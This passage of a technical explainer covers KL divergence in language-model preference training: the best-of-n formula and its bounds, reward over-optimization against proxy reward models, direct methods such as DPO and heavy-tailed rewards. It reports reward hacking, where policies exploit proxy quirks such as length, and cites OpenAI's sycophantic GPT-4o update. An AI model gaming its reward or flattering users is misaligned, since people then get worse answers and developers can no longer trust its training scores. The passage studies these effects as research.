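Even with full access to both models, the measured distance would depend on how the base model was prompted. Stiennon and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models just the post, but they filled the pretrained model's prompt, up to 1,999 tokens, with examples of posts and good summaries, because without them it was unlikely to write a summary. A trained summarizer would probably look fairly close to the pretrained model with these examples, but it would look much farther from the same model without them. A good part of that larger distance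 would reflect only that the trained model has been trained to summarize without examples.

Anthropic's figure comes closest to measuring distance from a prompted base model. Anthropic's preference training started from a context-distilled model that performed about as well as the plain language model with example dialogues in its prompt. If those two models also gave similar probabilities to whole replies, which similar performance does not guarantee, the finished assistants were typically within about 100 nats of a well-prompted base model.

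## How much divergence does picking the best of n responses cost?

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference model. The divergence between the distribution of the kept responses and the model's own distribution is log n − (n−1)/n. No such formula exists for a trained policy, so best-of-n is a convenient standard for judging how large a divergence such as 10 nats is.

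### The derivation

A response's percentile, u, is the chance that a new response sampled from the reference model for the same prompt scores no higher. A response at u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90 percent of what the model would write. We assume for now that responses never tie or repeat.

A single response is equally likely to land at any percentile, so the density of u is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses lands below a given percentile t only if all n of them do, which has probability t^n. The derivative of this gives the density for the chosen response:

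n · u^(n−1).

The density for a single draw is 1, so this expression is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u. With n = 4, the top response becomes 4 times as likely, the median response half as likely, and a response at the 10th percentile 1/250 as likely.

The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses:

KL = log n + (n−1) · (average of log u).

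Under the density n · u^(n−1), the average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes picking the best of n responses as roughly like keeping only the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a divergence of log n. The true divergence is almost 1 nat lower when n is large, because the best of n responses falls outside the top 1/n more than a third of the time.

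| n | Divergence (nats) | Win rate against a single response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.90% |
| 8,192 | 8.0 | 99.988% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats of divergence once n is more than a few. Going from 64 to 60,000 responses takes almost a thousand times as much computation but only triples the divergence.

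The best of n responses beats a single response with probability n/(n+1), as judged by the reward model that selected it. If we draw n + 1 responses and set one aside at random as the single response, it has a 1/(n+1) chance of being the best of them all. Otherwise, the best of the other n beats it. The win rate would be lower if people were judging, since even a good reward model often disagrees with them. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with individual labelers on only about 70 percent of pairs of summaries written by the same supervised model.

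### Why the formula is only an upper bound

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. It can be far above the true divergence when responses repeat.

The simplest example is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the probability of returning the better response approaches 1. That response has probability 1/2 under the base model, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 4, the true divergence is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 60,000, the true divergence is 0.69 nats and the formula gives 10. The win rate against a single response levels off at 75 percent, counting a tie as half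 a win, because half of the single responses are already the better one.

The divergence also levels off for any finite set of responses. With enough draws, best-of-n always returns the top-scoring response, and the divergence settles at −log ε, where ε is the reference probability of that response. If the model has L equally likely responses, this happens at around n = L. The divergence can also rise in steps. In another of Beirami and colleagues' examples, the model has five possible responses. The top-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The divergence first settles near log 4, or 1.4 nats, while the top-scoring response is unlikely to be drawn, then starts climbing toward 9.2 nats as n approaches 10,000.

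For long, open-ended responses, the formula is nearly exact. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 64 and δ equal to one in a million, this bound is 0.008 nats. A 48-token response whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about 4 in 10^15, so repeats are rare even among 60,000 draws. The formula can be loose for short factual answers. With Google's Gemma 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it was already loose at about 20 draws.

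Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator for such cases, which uses the reference probability ε of the response actually chosen:

(1−ε)^n · [log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)^n] · log{[1 − (1−ε)^n]/ε}.

The expression treats the chosen response as the best one possible. The second part is the exact contribution of a top response with probability ε, and the first part applies the percentile calculation to everything below it. The result is close to the usual formula when nε is very small and close to −log ε when it is large. For the two-response model with n = 4, the expression gives 0.50 nats, compared with the true 0.46. Averaged over draws, the estimate stayed at or above the true divergence in tens of thousands of random numerical tests, though the team has no proof that it always does. The estimate can be noisy when a rare, high-scoring response appears in only some batches.

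*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof of the bound, which covers cases where different responses share a reward. The proof uses the data processing inequality, by which applying the same operation to samples from two distributions can't increase the divergence between them. Best-of-n selects among reward percentiles, and converting those percentiles back into responses is such an operation, so it can't increase the divergence. The formula is exact when rewards vary continuously and no two responses have the same reward.

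Mroueh also bounds other measures, including the KL divergence with the reference model as the first argument, which is at most n − 1 − log n. For n = 64 this bound is 59 nats, compared with 3.2 in the usual order. It is larger because the reference model regularly writes low-scoring responses that best-of-64 almost never returns.

### How close best-of-n comes to the best possible trade

At a given divergence, some policy has the highest win rate that any policy could have. The win rate equals the average percentile u of the policy's responses, so finding this policy is the penalized problem of preference training with u as the reward. Its solution multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(c·u), where a larger c means more divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive its win rate and its cost:

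win rate = [(c−1)·e^c + 1] / [c·(e^c − 1)]

KL = c · (win rate) − log[(e^c − 1)/c].

Best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. At the KL divergence of best-of-2, which is 0.19 nats, the highest possible win rate is 67.6 percent, and best-of-2 achieves 66.7 percent. At the divergence of best-of-4, the two figures are 80.4 and 80.0 percent, and at the divergence of best-of-16 they differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point. For larger n, the matching value of c is close to n + 1, so picking the best of 16 gives nearly the distribution that preference training would reach with the percentile as its reward and a KL coefficient β of 1/17.

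The match is exact with a slightly different reward, the logarithm of the percentile u, and β equal to 1/(n−1). The penalized optimum then weights each probability by u^(n−1), just as best-of-n does. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the two densities to show when they coincide.

These results assume that individual responses are very unlikely, but best-of-n can achieve a good win rate for its divergence even when they are not. Beirami and colleagues considered a model with only three responses, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The best-of-n and optimal policies gave these responses visibly different probabilities, but their win rates at equal divergence were almost the same.

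Average reward is a different goal because it depends on how much better one response is than another. Mroueh proves an upper limit for rewards whose tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. No policy, however it is trained, can raise the average reward by more than σ·√(2·KL).

When the rewards follow a bell curve exactly, the penalized optimum reaches the ceiling and best-of-n falls a little short. Best-of-4 gains 1.03 standard deviations of reward, compared with a ceiling of 1.13 at the same divergence. Best-of-1,000 gains 3.24, compared with a ceiling of 3.44. In this case, n can also be roughly converted to β, because the optimum's divergence is σ²/(2β²) nats. Best-of-64, at 3.2 nats, corresponds to a β of about 0.4σ. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a related conversion under what it calls strong assumptions.

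Best-of-n earns a much lower average reward than the best policy with the same divergence when a few rare responses are worth far more than the rest. Suppose one response in 1,000 earns a reward of 100 and all others earn between 0 and 1. Best-of-4 returns a high-reward response 0.4 percent of the time. A policy with the same divergence of 0.64 nats could return one about 15 percent of the time if it improved nothing else.

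Mroueh also bounds the divergence between best-of-n and the policy with the highest average reward within a divergence of log n from the base model. For rewards spread evenly between −1 and 1, this bound is far too large to be informative at n = 16. It contains a factor of 1/√n, which shrinks as n grows, but it also contains the exponential of the reward's range divided by the penalty coefficient. That exponential grows with n because the coefficient shrinks as the allowed divergence grows. The results for win rate are much stronger.

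*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) takes a different approach and also finds that whether best-of-n is close to optimal depends on the measure. Among all methods that draw responses from a model and score them, best-of-n is suboptimal for average reward, but no other method can beat it on win rate by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. The paper argues that win rate is often the more natural goal in practice, and that this helps explain why such a simple method is so widely used.

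### Softer selection and imperfect rewards

The strength of best-of-n can be adjusted only by changing n, which must be a whole number. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a continuous parameter, λ. It draws n responses, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward. This approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ approaches zero, and drawing a single response as λ becomes very large. If λ stays fixed and n grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the penalized optimum with β equal to λ.

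*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) varies the number of responses instead. Its method, Best-of-Poisson, picks the best of 1 + k responses, where k is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. This multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by (1 + μu)·exp(μ(u − 1)). Without the first factor, this would be the optimal policy's exponential weighting, and the paper finds numerically that the difference in divergence between the two policies is negligible.

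The divergence formula depends only on how the reward ranks the responses, so the divergence is the same whether the ranking is good or bad. With an imperfect reward, a larger n makes it more likely that the reward model overrates the selected response. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes how errors in the reward affect ordinary and soft best-of-n. It derives upper bounds on their divergence and on their regret, which is the amount by which their reward falls short of the optimal policy's.

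Huang and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), prove that best-of-n can get worse when n is too large for the quality of the reward. They propose a sampling method that penalizes the chi-squared divergence, the average squared distance of the probability ratio from 1. Mroueh's bounds help explain why. When n goes from 64 to 1,000, the KL bound rises only from 3.2 to 5.9 nats, but the chi-squared bound, (n−1)²/(2n−1), rises from 31 to 499. Heavier selection therefore raises a chi-squared penalty much more than it raises the KL divergence.

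### The n that researchers have used, and training the result into a model

Most published uses of best-of-n stay below 7 nats of divergence. Stiennon and colleagues used values of n from 8 to 512, with a listed divergence of 1.2 to 5.2 nats, to produce some of the summaries that their labelers compared. They also tested values up to 2,048, or 6.6 nats. They drew these summaries at a temperature of 0.7, so the formula measures divergence from the model at that temperature and omits the divergence caused by lowering the temperature. For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a web browser, OpenAI reports that best-of-4 was enough to improve people's ratings significantly. The best-of-64 version outperformed the one trained with reinforcement learning, possibly because it could visit many more websites.

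Gao and colleagues used much larger values of n. They fitted a curve to results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000 draws. A single batch of N responses is enough to estimate the average best-of-n result for every n up to N. If the responses are ranked from worst to best, the k-th is the best in C(k−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) possible groups of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's result by its share of the groups and adding them up gives the estimate.

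In everyday use, best-of-64 would take 64 times as much compute to generate each answer. Training can limit this extra compute to a single stage by teaching the model to write in one attempt what the selection would have produced. Meta did this with Llama 2, which it fine-tuned on best-of-n responses.

The method of Gui and colleagues, BoNBoN, trains on both the best and the worst of each group of n. Because the best-of-n distribution is known exactly, so is the target for each pair. The log ratio of new to old probability should be higher for the best response than for the worst by an average of

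(n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)),

which is 18.1 nats for n = 8. The large gap comes mostly from the worst response, which best-of-8 almost never returns. The divergence of a perfect copy would still be only 1.2 nats. In an experiment on Anthropic's dialogue data with n = 8, the BoNBoN model reached a much higher win rate than models from other training methods that had changed the average length of responses by a similarly small amount.

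### Reading a trained policy's divergence as a selection ratio

When the divergence is above about 2 nats, the formula gives an equivalent n of roughly e^(KL+1). The relationship is simpler for a system that keeps drawing responses until one passes a fixed reward threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that its divergence is exactly −log w, where w is the share of responses that pass. A threshold with the same divergence as best-of-64 needs only about 24 draws on average, but wins slightly less often, 97.9 percent of the time compared with 98.5.

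| Policy | Nats | Equivalent best-of-n | Equivalent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, descriptive fiction | 6 | 1,100 | Top 1 in 400 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful fiction | 10 | 60,000 | Top 1 in 22,000 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer | 14 | 3.3 million | Top 1 in 1.2 million |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer | 18 | 180 million | Top 1 in 66 million |

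The team measured the values for the two summarizers on its final policies. They are consistent with the ceiling of about 23 nats implied by the larger model's β and human ratings. In three runs against an earlier reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 raised the divergence from 3.8 to 9.4 and then to 19 nats. Picking the best of n responses would produce a divergence of 3.8 nats with an n of about 120, and 19 nats with an n of nearly 500 million.

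These conversions give only a sense of scale. Reinforcement learning diverges more from the base model than best-of-n does for the same reward, so a policy 10 nats from its base model has usually gained less reward than picking the best of 60,000 responses would give. Some of its divergence may also be unrelated to the reward.

Averaging over prompts makes the conversion from divergence to an equivalent n even less exact, because best-of-n diverges by nearly the same amount on every open-ended prompt and a trained policy may not. A policy that moves 2 nats on half its prompts and 18 on the other half averages 10 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 60,000. But the equivalent n is about 20 for the first half and 180 million for the second.

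Best-of-n can never make a response more than n times as likely, while training has no such limit. For example, a trained policy could answer as the reference model would 80% of the time and otherwise write one fixed text to which the reference model gives a probability of e^−50, about 1 in 5 × 10^21. Its divergence would be 9.5 nats, slightly less than that of best-of-60,000, but 60,000 samples from the reference model would almost certainly not include that text.

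## How much reward does each unit of divergence buy, and when does more do harm?

In Anthropic's 2022 training runs, the reward model's score rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times as much divergence. The pattern was clearest with the largest reward model, which had 52 billion parameters. Reward rose with the square root of divergence at roughly the same rate for policies of different sizes, which suggests that a run on a small model could help predict the gain from training a large one.

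The researchers explained the square root by treating training as a small change to the policy. The divergence starts at zero, its lowest possible value, so a small change raises it in proportion to the square of the change. The reward is not expected to be at a peak there, because nobody has optimized the starting policy for it, so it rises in direct proportion to the change. Suppose again that the reference model apologizes in 10 percent of its responses. Raising the rate to 11 percent adds 0.0005 nats of divergence, and raising it to 12 percent adds 0.0021, about four times as much for twice the change.

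They also speculated about whether preference training teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on some of its existing behavior, though they suspected the question might be ill-defined. They proposed counting training as concentration as long as the reward stays linear in the square root of the divergence, and guessed that this line might be an upper bound on the reward at each divergence. Mroueh's ceiling of σ·√(2·KL) is such a bound for rewards that follow a bell curve.

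### The ceiling and its proof

Measure the reward r from its average under the reference model ρ, and let K be the policy's divergence from ρ. For any positive number t, let π_t be the distribution that weights each response by ρ · exp(t·r). This is the optimum of the penalized objective when β is 1/t. The policy's divergence from π_t is

KL(π ‖ π_t) = K − t · (average of r under π) + log(average of exp(t·r) under ρ),

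and it can't be negative. If r follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ under the reference model, the average of exp(t·r) is exp(t²σ²/2). Rearranging gives

average of r under π ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This is true for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where both of its terms equal σ√(K/2), so

gain in average reward ≤ σ√(2K).

The policy that reaches this ceiling slides the whole bell curve to the right without changing its width.

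| Divergence (nats) | Largest possible gain | Extra gain from one more nat | How often the reference model scores at least that high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2σ | 0.45σ | 1 in 44 |
| 8 | 4σ | 0.24σ | 1 in 32,000 |
| 18 | 6σ | 0.16σ | 1 in a billion |
| 50 | 10σ | 0.10σ | 1 in 10^23 |

The last row is more a calculation than a prediction, because it assumes that rewards still follow a bell curve ten standard deviations from the mean. Nobody can sample enough responses to check that assumption, and it must fail at some point for any reward that has a maximum.

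The proof also weakens the conjecture about skills, because it shows that a straight line doesn't mean the change was small. In the bell-curve case the line stays exactly straight at any divergence, including 50 nats, where a typical response has become about 5 × 10^21 times more likely. The ideal policy still only reweights what the reference model could write, which fits the idea of concentrating existing behavior. But at 50 nats, that behavior includes text the reference model would practically never produce.

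Another problem with the straight line is that the reward on its vertical axis came from the same model used to train the policy. Anthropic tested how much this matters by splitting its preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. It then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed early in training, but later the unused model gave the lower score, so some of the later gains depended on quirks of one reward model. Lambert uses this test in *Lecture 9* of his post-training course to illustrate over-optimization, the stage at which the training score still rises while real quality falls. The problem was more visible in some of Anthropic's early policies, which told users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure.

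### A reward model in place of people

Anthropic's split-data test compares one learned score with another, and both may share the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues wanted to plot true quality against divergence, but collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much. In place of human labelers, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Its score is the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary written instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred.

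The team used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores are called proxy rewards. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They normalized the gold reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the starting policy.

The gold reward first rose with divergence and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Two simple formulas fit the gold curves. With d for the square root of the divergence,

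best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b·log d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. (The paper calls them α and β, but the β there has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). The peak is therefore at a divergence of a²/(4b²) nats, and its height is a²/(4b). One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the maximum. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at e^(2(a/b − 1)) nats, and its height is b·e^(a/b − 1).

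The paper plots the fitted constants without printing their values, but measuring everything relative to the peak still gives the shape of each curve.

| Divergence, as a share of the divergence at the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 68% |
| 25% | 75% | 85% |
| 50% | 91% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200% | 83% | 92% |
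| 400% | 0% | 61% |

Best-of-n has lost its entire gain by four times the peak divergence, and reinforcement learning, on the fitted curve, by about 7.4 times. Both curves are flat near the top, so a team that stops at a quarter of the peak divergence gets 75 to 85 percent of the available gain. A team that doesn't know exactly where the peak is therefore gives up little by stopping well short of it.

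Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted later results up to n = 60,000 well. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. The reinforcement learning formula had no such test, although the team checked that a fit to the early part of each curve extrapolated to the rest. That formula also can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix the slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

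Larger proxies did better, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a worked for every size and only b changed. The peak's position is very sensitive to b. For example, with invented values, lowering b enough to raise a/b from 2 to 3 would move the peak from 7 nats to 55.

More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. One pass over four times as much data helped a good deal, but making four passes over the same data did no better than one.

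Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain a peak. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Of each point gained on the proxy, a fixed share is then real:

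variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise).

If the two variances are equal, only half of each gain in the proxy score is real improvement, and the rest is due to chance. Even so, the gold reward never stops rising.

The true reward can fall only if the proxy's errors become more harmful as the policy moves away from the base model. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy starts writing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. On this account, noise mostly determines a, and failures on unfamiliar text mostly determine b. When a reader of the paper doubted that the effects could be separated so neatly, Gao and colleagues replied that some of the noise could be separated, but agreed that the rest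 was "a bit blurry."

In one published example, best-of-n uses a proxy with 12 million parameters to select answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and its proxy score rose to 0.90 while its gold score fell to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, described as a structural vulnerability that lets water in. Its proxy score was 0.95, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

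As that result illustrates, the gold reward is only a stand-in for human judgment. The experiment captures over-optimization caused by differences between the proxy reward models and the gold model, but not by differences between the gold model and human judgment. In the conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound on over-optimization. They expect the underestimate to be worse for the larger proxies, which are closest in size to the gold model. They also warn against extrapolating to models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, since theirs were too weak to do so.

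Outside an experiment, developers may have no gold score with which to locate the peak. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed almost anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert recounts that training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in comparison tests preferred the new version. Some expert testers felt something was off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

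New labels should push the peak further out, because they let the team retrain the proxy on the kind of text that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues work out how far under two assumptions: the constants stay the same from round to round, and the square roots of the divergences add up. If k rounds of reinforcement learning each cover an equal part of the distance d, the gold reward is

d · (a − b·log d + b·log k).

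With k rounds, the peak would be k times as high and occur at k² times the divergence. Two rounds, for example, would double the peak gain at four times the divergence, so the peak gain would still grow with the square root of divergence. The team didn't test this prediction and notes that it must fail when the rounds become very short.

### Reinforcement learning pays more for the same reward

In these experiments, reinforcement learning took far more divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Lambert estimates from the published curves that the difference is about tenfold.

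Best-of-n and reinforcement learning have nearly the same target, as *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) also proves for a simplified model of long responses. The extra divergence must therefore come from how reinforcement learning reaches that target. Best-of-n only selects among the reference model's responses, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy the previous step produced, so changes that don't increase the reward can accumulate.

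If a policy trained to a divergence of 10 nats needs ten times as much divergence as best-of-n to reach the same reward, it has gained only as much as best-of-n does at 1 nat, which is roughly the gain from picking the best of six samples. At 10 nats, best-of-n would pick the best of about 60,000.

Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n, although at first it needed a larger rise in proxy reward for the same gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence, the two methods looked much more alike. They therefore warn against using divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimized a policy. At ten nats of divergence, best-of-n can be well past its peak gold reward for a weak proxy, while the gold reward from reinforcement learning is still rising.

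The comparison slightly overstates the divergence of best-of-n. It uses the usual formula, which Beirami and colleagues showed to be an upper bound, and the true divergence is lower when short answers repeat, as they do for some instructions. Correcting for this would make the difference larger.

### Whether the penalty helps

In the test by Gao and colleagues, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, a penalty on divergence limited how far the policy moved but didn't change the gold reward at any given divergence. A team could have got the same result by training without a penalty and stopping early.

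The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy reward and actual quality. Gao and colleagues guessed that this was related to the extra training steps a penalized run needs to reach the same divergence. They said that other settings had not always produced the same behavior, and that they were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper.

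Lambert states the opposite in his book, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence but requires more training steps. One experiment that is acknowledged to be sensitive to its settings isn't enough to settle which view is right. PPO also limits the size of each update, which restrains every run, including those with no explicit penalty.

### Training without a separate reward model

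Direct methods such as DPO have no separate proxy for the policy to exploit, yet they show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same kind of preference pairs. The team trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones for 256 posts.

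Win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew. Many runs peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as divergence kept increasing. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and deteriorated almost at once. IPO showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

The effect of model size differs from what Gao and colleagues found, probably because a direct method uses the same network as both policy and reward model. In DPO, the reward is β times the log ratio of policy to reference probability, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

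The reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. The data support a win rate that rises and then falls as divergence grows, but they give little basis for choosing between the two formulas.

Preference pairs cover only a tiny part of what a model could write, so direct methods such as DPO can shift probability to responses outside the data. Suppose there are three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second responses, with opposite results. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for those two responses, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy can reach that minimum by giving each a probability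 of one half, or by giving each a millionth and the rest to the third response, which no labeler saw.

Length was one feature that the models exploited, and smaller models and those held to a small divergence relied on it most. The team suggests that a policy with little capacity or a tight limit on divergence relies on the simplest feature that predicts preference. A low divergence therefore does not guarantee that the policy has improved in the way people wanted. Correcting for length during training changed the curves but did not remove the decline.

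### Rewards with heavy tails

The square-root ceiling depends on extreme rewards being very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the ceiling can fail completely when extreme rewards are more common. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. With a heavy-tailed reward, for any target average reward and any divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target with less than that divergence.

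The construction makes extreme rewards slightly less rare. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference model scores above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. The average reward is then 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Responses scoring above 1,000 occur once in a billion. A policy that produces them 1 percent of the time, and otherwise writes what the reference model would, has an average reward of about 16.5. Its divergence is

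0.01 · ln(0.01/10^−9) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) = 0.15 nats, to a very close approximation.

That is a gain of 17 standard deviations. If rewards followed a bell curve, a divergence of 0.15 nats could produce a gain of at most 0.55 standard deviations. The same gain takes even less divergence if the policy chooses rarer and more extreme responses. If one in 100,000 of its responses scores above a million, it gains the 15 points with 0.0003 nats.

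A policy can earn a much higher proxy reward while its responses hardly improve. This can happen with almost no divergence from the reference model if the extreme scores are errors of the reward model and the true value of a response has light tails. The policy's true value is then almost the same as the reference model's. Holding the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, would not prevent this. Capping the reward would, but it could distort tasks such as trading, where rare large gains and losses matter.

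Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Ordinary selection of good responses raises the reward far more at the same divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so heavy tails can't be ruled out.

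If the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without bound as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues saw it fall instead, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think independence failed, and that the responses the proxy most overrates tend to be bad ones. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open reward models.

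The guarantee can still fail when the proxy's errors average out to zero. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses more than 1 point from average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses closer to average. Then nearly all responses with extremely high proxy scores are ordinary ones with large positive errors.

### How much divergence the preference data can support

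The amount of preference data sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that with M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The theoretical model has a large pool of possible responses, with gold rewards drawn independently from the same normal distribution. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. The policy can use the results of M comparisons between pairs of responses chosen in advance, without knowledge of their rewards.

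The proof above already limits the gain to σ√(2K). For the limit from data, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. On average, then, it can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM relevant responses that appear in the data. The best of that many draws from a bell curve has an expected value of at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), which gives

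gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

One simple strategy is to compare every pair among √(2M) responses and choose the highest-ranked one that is relevant to the prompt. When M and K are large, this gains about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so the gain falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2. The gain scales the same way when labelers sometimes prefer the worse response, though this scaling may take more data to appear.

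In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model supplied the gold reward. The team took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, drew 600 responses to each from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and paired the responses into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and all 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward at any n. They also tried reweighting the sampled responses by the exponential of the proxy reward, which imitates the penalized optimum.

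They then fitted four curves to these peaks, each with a free starting level and slope. The table gives the share of variation each curve explains for some of the settings.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
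| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M. For the smallest proxy, the difference was never statistically significant, and with noisy labels, about a third of which were flipped, log M fit slightly better. With exact labels, √log M fit significantly better for the two larger proxies.

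The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. As M goes from 600 to 300,000, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and √log M departs from a straight line in log M by only about 4 percent of its total rise. The test would be sharper if the fit had no free starting level, because the gain at the top of the range would then be 40 percent larger than at the bottom under √log M, and nearly twice as large under log M. The team increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. Some of the improvement may come from a wider range of prompts rather than more comparisons.

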